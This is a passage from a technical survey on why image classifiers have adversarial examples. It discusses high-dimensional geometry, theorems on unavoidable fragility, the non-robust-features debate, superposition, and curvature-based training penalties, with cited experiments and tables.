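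Ford and colleagues compared the formula with several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level σ that caused errors 1% of the time, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most images, the error they found was close to the predicted distance of 2.33σ. The formula can predict distances fairly well even when it predicts error rates poorly, because the distance depends only weakly on the error rate. At the same σ, lowering the error rate from 1% to 0.01% increases the predicted distance from 2.33σ to 3.72σ, a factor of only 1.6. These results are therefore compatible with the tests by Sutton and colleagues, in which the flat formula badly underestimated how often noise succeeds.

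The limit applies to noisy copies, but the original image can be much farther from the nearest error than they are. If d = 3,072 and σ = 0.1, the noise almost always has a length close to 5.54. If the errors fill everything outside a ball of radius 5.76 around the original, only about 0.1% of the noisy copies are errors. A typical noisy copy is about 0.22 from the nearest error, within the limit of 0.31. The original is 5.76 away, almost 19 times as far as it would be from a flat boundary with the same error rate.

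The shape of the boundary therefore affects how robust the original image is, even when the error rate in noise is fixed. A boundary that closes in evenly from all sides would make ordinary images far more robust than a flat boundary would. The boundaries Paiton and colleagues measured tend to recede on average instead. Ford and colleagues found one clear exception to the formula for flat boundaries, an MNIST network that adversarial training had made more robust to small changes but not more accurate in noise.

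### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on data whose distribution is fully known. They trained networks to tell which of two spheres a point lies on. Both spheres are centred on the origin in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. Every point on a sphere is equally likely, and the correct answer depends only on the point's distance from the origin.

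Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on. It then classified 20 million new points without error. They still found errors with an attack that could move a point only along its own sphere, where a changed answer is always wrong. On the inner sphere, the nearest errors they found were 0.18 away on average, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The attack found no errors in fewer than 100 dimensions, although some may have existed.

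Their theorem applies to any classifier of these spheres. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

For a given error rate, errors are furthest from the other points on the sphere when they form a cap, the part that a flat surface cuts off. If one point in 10 million is an error and d = 500, the average distance from a point to even a cap is only 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data. Wherever errors were common enough to count, they were about as far from typical points as their error rate allows.

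The theorem does not explain why there are errors in the first place. One of the three designs, a network with quadratic units, helps to answer that. After a rotation of the axes, it computes a weighted sum of squared coordinates and answers "inner sphere" if the sum is below 1:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 < 1$$

The network makes no errors if every α lies between 0.59 (1/1.3²) and 1. On a random point, the squared coordinates are spread over all 500 axes, so the sum is close to the average α. The network can therefore be right almost always even if most of the individual α values are wrong, as long as their average is about right. An attacker can then move a point on the inner sphere towards the axes where α is above 1.

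With 50 million training points, the quadratic network learned a correct value for every α and had no adversarial examples. With one million, most of the values were wrong, even though Gilmer and colleagues estimated an error rate of no more than one in 100 billion. They also started a network with every α correct and continued training. Training lowered the average loss further by making the network more confident on typical points, but this made some values of α incorrect, and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

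### Theorems about every classifier

Several theorems extend the argument beyond spheres, and each makes an assumption about how the data are spread out. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, considered images in the cube where every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, where a density of 1 means images of pure uniform noise. Suppose that the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube to this class. A random image from the class is then misclassified or has an adversarial example within a distance ε with probability at least

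$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula in this form, correcting a misprint in the original exponent. For uniform noise, the formula guarantees that at least 99.3% of images are within a distance of 1 of an error or another class, while opposite corners of the CIFAR-10 cube are 55 apart. But there is no guarantee at distance 1 once U exceeds about 145, and natural images are far more concentrated than that.

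Shafahi and colleagues showed that the number of dimensions does not set the limit. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that when each block is b pixels wide, the distance at which every classifier becomes fragile grows by a factor of exactly b. The change per pixel therefore stays the same, as it did when Tanay and Griffin enlarged digits for a linear classifier. Ordinary training still produced more fragile classifiers on the enlarged digits. Since the fundamental limit had not changed, the added fragility must have come from the training. They also compared digits of 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 images, which have almost the same number of input values. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs, which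 lowers U.

A different assumption is that images come from a smooth generator, a function that turns k random numbers from a bell curve into a picture. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved that if the picture never changes by more than L times the change in those numbers, and no class contains more than half of the pictures, then at least 83% of the pictures lie within 2L of another class. If L = 1 and pictures are scaled so that a typical one has length √k, this guaranteed distance is 20% of a picture's length when k is 100 and 2% when k is 10,000. These percentages don't depend on the number of pixels.

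Here too a flat boundary is the most robust, but it has to be flat in the space of the k random numbers and may be strongly curved in the input space. Boundaries of other shapes can be far less robust than the theorem allows. If k is 100 and two classes alternate like the squares of a chessboard, each with sides of length 1, more than 99% of points lie within 0.05 of the other class, compared with 4% for a single flat boundary through the centre.

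Trained networks fall far short of the robustness that the theorem allows. With a generator that takes 100 random numbers, the theorem guarantees that for a quarter of CIFAR-10 images, a change of at most 10% of the image's length can alter any classifier's answer. The measured figure was 0.02% for an ordinary network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. When the changed image also had to be one that the generator could produce, the figures rose to 0.59% and 0.83%. The 10% may be too high because the estimate of the generator's smoothness may be too cautious, but it would have to be 500 times too high to account for the ordinary network's 0.02%.

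*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) proves a theorem without assumptions about data by counting all possible digital images. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels and any class that contains at most half of them, changing at most 584 of an image's 150,528 values is enough to change the classifier's answer for about 98% of the images in the class. The drawback of counting all possible images is that nearly all of them look like static.

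Dai and Gifford point out that the theorem also applies to people, because a person who labels images is a classifier too. Most images that a person can barely recognise are presumably so noisy that a few hundred changes would make them unrecognisable. But a person does not mistake a panda for an indri after a change of length 0.024. Since the theorem's limit applies equally to people and networks, it can't explain why they differ on photographs.

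### How much room real images leave

These theorems would answer the question for natural images if those images were distributed as the theorems assume. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. They searched for a region that contains a given share of a dataset's images but gains as few others as possible when it is expanded by ε in every direction. If a classifier made errors only in such a region, an attacker who could change each image by up to ε would cause errors on only a few more images.

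For changes measured in the maximum norm, they put boxes around dense clusters of training images and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. For Euclidean changes, they used a union of balls. The table compares the best regions, measured on test images, with the robust networks they used as a benchmark.

| Images and size limit | Share in the region | Share after it grows | Network's error | Network's error under attack |
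|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 per pixel | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, Euclidean 1.5 | 1.08% | 2.12% | 1.00% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

In the first row, the network comes close to the best region that the search could find. In the other two, its error under attack is far higher than the geometry of the data requires. The true limits may be lower, because a better search could find regions that grow less. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration is not the only reason networks are fragile. The benchmarks are old, and their results don't show how far newer networks are from the limit. The search also finds only a region of errors, not a network that makes them.

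Measuring the distance between classes is another way to test whether robustness is possible. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that in four datasets, images of different classes are much farther apart than the size of a typical attack. If every pair of inputs from different classes is at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that no change shorter than r can fool. A nearest-neighbour classifier can achieve this, as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's argument showed. It makes no errors on the data, so the theorems about rules that make some errors don't apply to it.

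The rule depends on knowing where every possible member of a class lies, not just the training images. The separation was also measured on finite datasets, so some unseen images may be closer together. The result shows that an accurate and robust rule is possible for the images in those datasets, but not that a network can learn it from them.

*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) restates a more general condition that Pal and co-authors proved. When the classes are equally common, a robust classifier can exist only if nearly all of each class fits into a set whose volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension d grows. If these sets are also far enough apart, a robust classifier exists.

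Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked the first half of this condition by measuring the same pictures at several resolutions. They used photographs of vegetable seeds and food, as well as AI-generated images, and fitted a box around each class along its principal directions. For the seeds, the average volume was about e^(−0.80d) at 32 by 32 pixels and e^(−2.91d) at 96 by 96, so the classes shrink at least as fast as the condition requires. At 32 by 32 pixels, Shafahi and colleagues' theorem therefore gives no guarantee for changes shorter than about 28, half the diagonal of the cube. The volumes are rough, because only 300 pictures of each seed were originals and the rest were flipped, rotated or otherwise altered copies. The measurement also does not show whether the classes are far enough apart.

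The trained networks became easier to fool at higher resolution, even though higher resolution should leave more room for a robust rule. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked four kinds of network, with and without defences, at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400. They measured the mean squared change per value needed to fool 90% of the correctly classified images. For a classifier built on CLIP, this fell tenfold on the seeds, from 1.74 to 0.173 millionths. CLIP's preprocessing, which resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, may explain some of this fall, but the other networks showed the same general trend. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is how geometry and data interact or how the networks are designed.

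### A robust rule can exist and still be hard to learn

If robust rules exist for real images, training must be failing to find them. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) attributes this to the difficulty of learning robust classifiers that generalise to new images, and emphasises the amount of training data. Daniely cites a theorem by Schmidt and co-authors that robust learning can take significantly more examples than ordinary learning. The quadratic network is consistent with this, since it needed more than a million points to learn a rule with only 500 numbers that matter.

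More data may not be enough to learn a robust classifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes learning problems in which a robust classifier exists and the data are sufficient to identify it, but no efficient algorithm can find it if it belongs to a broad class that uses the data only through averages over many examples. An ordinary, fragile classifier for the same problems can be easy to learn. It is unknown whether image classification is such a problem.

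*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) separates whether vulnerable inputs exist from whether a particular attack can reach them. The isoperimetric theorems show only that such inputs exist, as Montanari and Wu remarked, so the success of simple gradient attacks must come from the learned scores.

High dimension explains how a network can pass millions of random tests and still have an error close to nearly every input, and why a modest error rate in noise implies errors close to most of the noisy copies. It doesn't explain why the errors exist. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with noise of 0.15, and it classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. Noise of that strength would almost never fool Tanay and Griffin's half-image classifier, even though that classifier has 10,000 inputs. In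 500 dimensions, the same quadratic network had adversarial examples after training on one million points and none after training on 50 million.

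## Is the cause the features a network uses, not the shape of its rule?

A boundary may pass close to images because having it there makes the network more accurate. If photographs of dogs tend to contain a faint pattern that photographs of cats lack, responding strongly to that pattern helps a network tell them apart, but it also lets an attacker change the network's answer by adding or removing the pattern. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial examples can arise in this way. Networks learn patterns that predict the label even on new images, but some of these patterns are easy to alter and mean nothing to people.

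### Useful patterns that are easy to alter

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as how furry an image looks, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. A useful feature is non-robust if this average becomes negative once an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to every input:

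$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

For a linear feature f with gradient g, the worst change of length ε lowers the average from ρ to ρ − ε‖g‖, so the feature is non-robust when ρ/‖g‖ is less than ε. This ratio is the average distance from the inputs to the boundary where f is zero, counting distances on the wrong side as negative. For linear features, "non-robust" therefore means that the boundary is close to the inputs on average.

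A small example in the style of their theoretical model shows why training would lead a classifier to use such a feature. Suppose the first coordinate of an input averages 1 in class A and −1 in class B, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. The second coordinate averages 0.01 in class A and −0.01 in class B, with a standard deviation of 0.005. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate is right 84% of the time, and its boundary is 1 away from each class average. The most accurate classifier uses both coordinates and is right 98.7% of the time, but it gives the second 400 times as much weight as the first, so its boundary is only 0.0125 away from each class average.

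This boundary is tilted along a direction in which the data vary little, like the one in Tanay and Griffin's account. But here the tilt makes the classifier accurate and isn't caused by overfitting, so more data would not remove it.

### Learning from wrong labels

To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images whose labels look wrong to a person:

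1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Pick a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that always takes the next class in the list, so that every dog gets the target "frog".
3. Alter the image by a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, using projected gradient descent, so that the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Label the altered image with the target class. It still looks like a dog, but its label is now "frog".
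5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

They did the same with ImageNet photographs, sorted into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects, and limited the length of the change to 3.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
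| Altered, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 original classes in the nine groups are breeds of dog or similar animals, so always answering "dog" would be right about 58% of the time.

The fixed rule is the stricter test. A network that learned only from what people can see would learn to call dogs frogs, and would get nearly every ordinary test image wrong. But the new network gave the true class for 43.7% of test images and the next class in the list for 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues made the alterations against an adversarially trained network, whose answers seldom change under such small alterations, the new network gave the true class for 5.8% of test images and the next class for 65.5%.

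The result with random targets is weaker evidence than its higher accuracy suggests. Random labels make the original image's visible content useless for predicting the label, so even a faint trace of a visible feature added by the attack can become the best available clue. For example, if the attack makes the colours of images labelled "frog" slightly more frog-like, a new network can learn to recognise frogs from those colours. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary images after training on the random-target set, but only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, after training on the fixed-rule set. Visible features therefore explain part of the random-target result but apparently none of the fixed-rule result.

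Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. They took an adversarially trained network and rebuilt each training image by altering an unrelated image until it produced the same response in the network's last internal layer as the original. A network trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt images classified 85.4% of normal test images correctly, and 21.9% under attacks of length 0.5. Training on the original images gave 95.3% and 0%. Both networks had flat pieces and were trained by gradient descent, so flatness and gradient descent cannot explain the difference.

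However, adversarial training on the original images gave 70.9% under the same attacks, so most of the achievable robustness was still missing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment with AutoAttack and measured 18.9% accuracy at length 0.5, close to the original figure. Accuracy dropped to 12.4% when each pixel value could change by up to 4/255, which is a harsher test because changing every value by 4/255 gives a length of 0.87.

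### Why the same change fools different networks

The feature account offers a simple reason why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If a faint pattern really predicts the label, independently trained networks are likely to find it, and a change that flips the pattern will fool all of them.

Ilyas and colleagues checked this with five network designs. They trained each design on the fixed-rule images, which they had altered to fool a ResNet-50, and measured its accuracy on ordinary images. They also trained each design normally and measured how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled that design too. The designs that were more accurate after training on the altered images were also fooled more often. Five designs is a small sample, and a general similarity to ResNet-50 could explain both results.

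Transfer is also weak evidence against explanations based on shape, because some of them predict it too. The change that fools all of Vardi and colleagues' two-layer networks runs from one class average to the other when the classes are equally common. An input's position along that line is a useful feature, so the shape and feature explanations describe the same direction in this case.

### Examples that teach a new network nothing

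In August 2019, the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper. In one of them, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that hardly transfer. He trained ten more networks of the same design as the target, from different random starting weights. His attack pushed the target network towards a wrong class t while keeping the other ten on the correct class y, by minimising

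$$L(f, x, t) + \text{average over } i \text{ of } L(f_i, x, y)$$

where f is the target network, the fᵢ are the other ten, and L is the loss. He then tested the examples on freshly trained networks that had played no part in the attack, and repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools the target network | Fools a new network | After relabelling: true class | After relabelling: next class |
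|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, length 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, length 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Ordinary, 8/255 per value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, 8/255 per value | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Networks trained on the non-transferring examples learned only the visible, shifted labels. The examples fooled their target almost every time but contained no pattern that helped with ordinary images. A network can therefore have weaknesses of its own as well as ones it shares with other networks. Its own weaknesses could come from what remains of its starting weights after training, since starting weights differ between networks.

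Nakkiran also built a problem in which no useful feature is easy to alter. The images are the size of CIFAR-10 pictures and are either all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or 1 and slight noise. Of these images, 10% have the wrong label. A linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel value. A ResNet-18 was also robust after one pass through 10,000 training images. Once it had fitted 99.9% of them, including those with wrong labels, changes of 0.01 per value flipped its answer on almost every test image. Tanay and Griffin saw the same effect when they forced a linear classifier to fit pictures of pure noise.

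Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, that some adversarial examples are "bugs" in this sense. They had meant to claim only that useful features are partly responsible, so fixing the bugs would not be enough. They also pointed out that the examples that did not transfer were the ones from which a new network learned nothing, as their account of transfer predicts.

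### Copying a boundary from its errors

A new network might also learn from the altered images because they reveal where the first network's boundary lies. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from another's mistakes on unaltered images. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, had it label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these images with the wrong labels classified 49.7% of ordinary test images correctly. He also had a digit classifier label pictures of clothing, and a network trained on those pictures and labels recognised 91% of MNIST digits.

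Engstrom and colleagues answered that an image the first network mislabels can still contain a useful feature. If the first network calls a horse on grass a frog because it associates green with frogs, the new network can learn the same association, which helps it recognize real frogs. They also noted that the labels on Nakkiran's non-transferring examples matched the first network's answers, yet a new network learned nothing useful from them, so matching those answers is not enough.

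Shamir and colleagues explain the relabelling experiment with their dimpled manifold model, in which the boundary runs just above some images and just below others. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance ε below each cat image, and the network classifies everything below the boundary as guacamole. The experiment moves each cat image down by 2ε and labels it guacamole. A new network trained on the moved images puts its boundary about ε above them, which is where the first network's boundary was. The original cat images lie above this boundary, so the new network classifies them as cats. Shamir and colleagues say this explanation does not necessarily contradict the feature account.

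The best support for it may be a small example from Wallace's comment. He randomly labelled 32 random points in a square, so there were no useful features to find. He trained one network until it learned all 32 labels, then trained a second only on adversarial examples with the labels the first network gave them. The second network gave 23 of the original 32 points their original labels, while guessing would average 16. At least in two dimensions, a network can copy part of another's boundary without any features that generalise.

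For images, the argument also has to assume that "down" is the same direction for both networks, although thousands of directions lead away from the manifold. The non-transferring examples had also crossed the first network's boundary, so by the same argument a new network should have learned from them. It didn't, presumably because they had moved in directions that mattered only to the first network. Something must lead separate networks to share a direction, and either a feature that predicts the label or a common bias in training would do so.

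### Other ways of learning

If these patterns are real properties of the images, we might expect other learning methods to use them. Li and colleagues tested three methods that learn without labels. Contrastive learning gives two altered copies of the same image similar internal representations, masked image modelling fills in hidden patches, and diffusion models remove added noise. The training images came from a different experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. Each was an unrelated image with small changes that made an ordinary network respond to it as it would to an image of the labelled class. After each method had learned from these images, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on its representations and tested the classifier on ordinary images.

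In the original experiment, a network trained with labels on such a set reached 87.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Contrastive learning reached only 43% of its accuracy with normal images, and the worst method reached 31%. On images rebuilt to contain only robust features, every method kept at least 79% of its normal accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that the non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one method of learning.

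The results don't fully support that conclusion. A method that learns to rebuild a picture gains almost nothing from a pattern too faint to see, even if the pattern predicts the label well. In these images, the visible content belonged to an unrelated picture, so we should expect low accuracy with any faint pattern. The experiment does show that the training task helps determine which patterns a network becomes sensitive to.

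Their transfer tests support the same point. Adversarial examples transferred well between different designs trained with labels, but poorly between learning methods, even when the design was the same. But the separation is only partial. On CIFAR-10, attacks that maximised the contrastive loss reduced accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while a simpler attack that pushed the image's representation away from its original value reduced it to 33.2%.

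### When a network uses only a remnant

The pattern a network uses can be easy to alter because it is only a small part of a much larger one. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) analyse this in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, using d random inputs in d dimensions, each with its own class. Any two inputs are about √(2d) apart, so a nearest-neighbour classifier withstands changes of up to about √(d/2), or 39 for d = 3,072.

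If a linear network gives each input a score of 1 for its own class and 0 for every other class, the gradient of a class's score must be perpendicular to all d − 1 inputs of the other classes, which leaves only one possible direction. The class's own input is about 55 long, but its component along that direction is typically only about 1 long. The network's score for the class depends on this component alone, so removing it reduces the score from 1 to 0. Gao and colleagues prove that a change whose length does not depend on d can also raise another class's score to 1.

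They call this feature compression. The network uses very little of what distinguishes the input, and the part it uses is fragile only because it is so small. Deleting such a fragile feature from the data, as Ilyas and colleagues tried to do, would therefore remove part of a robust feature.

The example depends on having as many inputs as dimensions. With 1,000 random inputs in 3,072 dimensions, each input has a component of length about 46 perpendicular to all the others, and the linear classifier with the smallest weights would use all of it. Gao and colleagues extend the theory to nonlinear networks and to far more inputs, and report that its predictions closely match trained networks, including some for ImageNet. Compression is also a geometric explanation, because it implies that the gradient is almost perpendicular to the input. The argument from local linearity did not explain this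 small cosine.

### Many features in few directions

Superposition is another way robust features could produce a fragile network. A layer with n units has room for only n perpendicular directions, but it can store more than n features if their directions overlap slightly. The overlaps do little harm when few features are active at once. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and co-authors used small artificial networks to link superposition to adversarial examples.

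A calculation shows how the link could work. Suppose a layer with 1,000 units stores 100,000 features as random directions of length 1, and the next layer reads a feature by measuring the first layer's state along that feature's direction. Two such directions overlap by about 0.03. If the feature and ten others are active at strength 1, the others change the reading by only about 0.1, which is harmless if the next layer's threshold is 0.5.

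An attacker can instead change all 100,000 features very slightly, each in the direction that lowers the reading. The gradient of the reading with respect to the feature strengths has a length of about √(1 + 100,000/1,000), or 10, so a combined change of length 0.05 lowers the reading to 0.5. Without overlaps, the change would need a length of 0.5 to have the same effect. A random change of length 0.05 shifts the reading by less than 0.002.

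This is the argument that many small changes add up, applied inside the network. The fragility comes from how the network stores its features, so no single feature has to be fragile. The calculation assumes that an attacker can adjust every feature freely by changing pixels, and that the network doesn't cut off very weak signals, though ReLU units can. Toy models can show that superposition is enough to make a network fragile, but they can't show how much of an image classifier's fragility it causes.

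### An observation that would separate the explanations

Most of these accounts are compatible with an explanation based on the rule's shape. A feature account describes which patterns the gradient responds to, and a shape account describes how far away the boundary is along those patterns. The relabelling experiment shows that some of the patterns predict the label, but it does not measure distance, so by itself it cannot explain why the boundary is 0.2 away from an image rather than 28.

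The accounts do differ on what would happen if a network stopped using the useful but easily altered patterns. If those patterns keep the boundary close to the inputs, the boundary should move away and accuracy should fall. This happens in the two-coordinate example, where ignoring the second coordinate increases the distance to the boundary from 0.0125 to 1 and lowers accuracy by almost 15 percentage points. If leftover weights or overfitting keep the boundary close, it should stay about where it was.

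One could estimate this without retraining any network by measuring two distances for each test image. The first is the size of the smallest change that alters one network's answer. The second is the size of the smallest change that does so while leaving the scores of independently trained networks almost unchanged. If the boundary is nearly flat, the ratio of the second distance to the first shows how much of the gradient the networks share. If the second distance is only 15% longer, the shared part makes up about a quarter of the gradient's squared length, and the boundary would be almost as close without it. If it is ten times longer, the shared part makes up 99%. Training a new network on images altered by the shared part of the change, and relabelled to match, would then show whether that part helps it classify ordinary images.

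Nakkiran's results don't settle this, because he allowed changes up to a Euclidean length of 2.5, ten times the distance within which Paiton and colleagues found a boundary for 98% of images. Both kinds of change succeed within that limit, but the success rates don't show which kind can be shorter.

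## Does changing the shape of the rule make a network robust?

If the shape of a network's scores makes it fragile, training that changes the shape should also change its robustness. But it is hard to change only the shape. When Croce and colleagues enlarged the linear pieces around the data, their training term also pushed the boundary away from the data directly. Adversarial training also both flattens the boundary and moves it away. To test whether the flattening causes the robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, trained networks to be less curved without adversarial examples and measured how robust the networks became.

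### A penalty on curvature

The penalty acts on the training loss ℓ(x) at an image x. The Hessian H, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes how the gradient changes as x changes. Its eigenvalues are the loss's curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. If they are all close to zero, the loss is almost linear around x.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wanted to keep the sum of the squared eigenvalues small. For a CIFAR-10 image, H has 3,072 rows and columns, which is too many to compute at every training step. But the sum equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian vectors z, and one can estimate Hz by comparing the gradients at two nearby points. Instead of averaging over many vectors, they used a single direction in which the curvature tends to be high, the sign of the gradient scaled to length 1. For a step of length h, the penalty is then

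$$\lVert \nabla \ell(x + hz) - \nabla \ell(x) \rVert^2$$

In a ReLU network, the step has to be long enough to reach other linear pieces, because the slope of the scores changes only between them.

Networks that had already learned CIFAR-10 were trained with the penalty for 20 more epochs. The table shows their accuracy on unaltered images and on images altered by 20 steps of projected gradient descent, which could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

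| Network and images | Ordinary training | Curvature penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unaltered | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, unaltered | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

The curvature penalty gave networks most of the robustness that adversarial training does. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that lower curvature makes adversarially trained networks robust, rather than being a by-product of the training. The penalty has held up fairly well. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests published defences with AutoAttack, a network trained with the penalty has 38.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 44.0% for an early adversarially trained network.

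### A penalty on prediction errors

A year later, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalised a different quantity. They measured how far the loss can stray from the value that the gradient at x predicts, over all changes δ of up to ε per value:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\delta}\; \big|\,\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta \cdot \nabla \ell(x)\,\big|$$

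It follows directly that

$$|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x)| \;\le\; |\delta \cdot \nabla \ell(x)| + \gamma(\varepsilon, x)$$

If both terms on the right are small, no allowed change can raise the loss much. Qin and colleagues added both to the training loss. To estimate γ, they searched for the change with the largest prediction error by following that error's gradient. For ImageNet at 4/255, this search needed two steps, whereas their adversarial training used 30. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware.

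| Images and size limit | Training | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Local-linearity penalty | 86.3% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial training | 85.3% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Curvature penalty | 84.5% | 45.5% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Local-linearity penalty | 72.7% | 47.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Adversarial training | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | Local-linearity penalty | 51.2% | 6.1% |
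| ImageNet, 16/255 | Adversarial training | 64.1% | 6.3% |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from an attack that tries every wrong class in turn, and AutoAttack later gave the same 52.8% for the local-linearity penalty. The ImageNet figures are less certain because Qin and colleagues used a weaker attack on 1,000 test images, as trying all 1,000 classes would have taken days. At 16/255, the penalty's advantage disappears. Changes of that size visibly added parts of other objects to the photographs, so the limit may have been too high.

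Both penalties are now mainly of historical interest. Among the 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench, the one trained with the local-linearity penalty ranks 69th and the one trained with the curvature penalty ranks 87th. Later work has mostly used the same ideas to support other methods. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions that bend more gently largely prevent robust overfitting, in which a network's robustness on test images gets worse during adversarial training. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calculates an upper limit on a whole network's curvature from its layers. It uses such limits as a training penalty and to prove that an input has no adversarial example within some distance.

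### Why linearity can both hurt and help

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, yet these penalties make networks more robust by making them more linear. A one-dimensional example shows how both can be true. Suppose an input's correct class leads by 1, and an attacker can move the input a distance t in one direction. The table compares the distance at which the lead would reach zero if it kept falling at its initial rate with the distance at which it actually reaches zero.

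| Network | Lead after a move of t | Predicted distance | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep line | 1 − 10t | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gentle line | 1 − t | 1 | 1 |
| Downward curve | 1 − t − 50t² | 1 | 0.13 |
| Hidden cliff | 1 until t = 0.1, then falling by 100 per unit | None | 0.11 |

The steep line is the case Goodfellow and colleagues had in mind. It is linear, but fragile because its slope is large compared with its starting lead. The downward curve starts with the same slope as the gentle line but bends towards zero. Straightening the curve would move the boundary from 0.13 to 1, but the steep line is already straight, so it can't be improved this way. Some bends even help. For example, a lead of 1 − 10t + 30t² never reaches zero.

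For a lead s with initial slope g and downward curvature ν, the distance is

$$\frac{g}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu s}{g^2}} - 1\right)$$

With s = 1, g = 1 and ν = 100, this gives the 0.13 in the table. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved that the same expression is a lower bound on the distance to the boundary in a two-class problem if the loss is quadratic near the input. Here, g is the length of the loss's gradient, ν is the loss's largest curvature, and s is how much the loss must rise before the answer changes. For fixed g and s, the bound shrinks as the curvature grows.

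However, the penalties act on the loss, which can curve even when the lead changes linearly. The usual loss for two classes is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the lead. If m changes at a constant rate g, the loss has curvature g²p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. At a lead of 1, the curvature is about 20 for the steep line and 0.2 for the gentle one. A penalty on the loss's curvature therefore also discourages steep scores, even linear ones.

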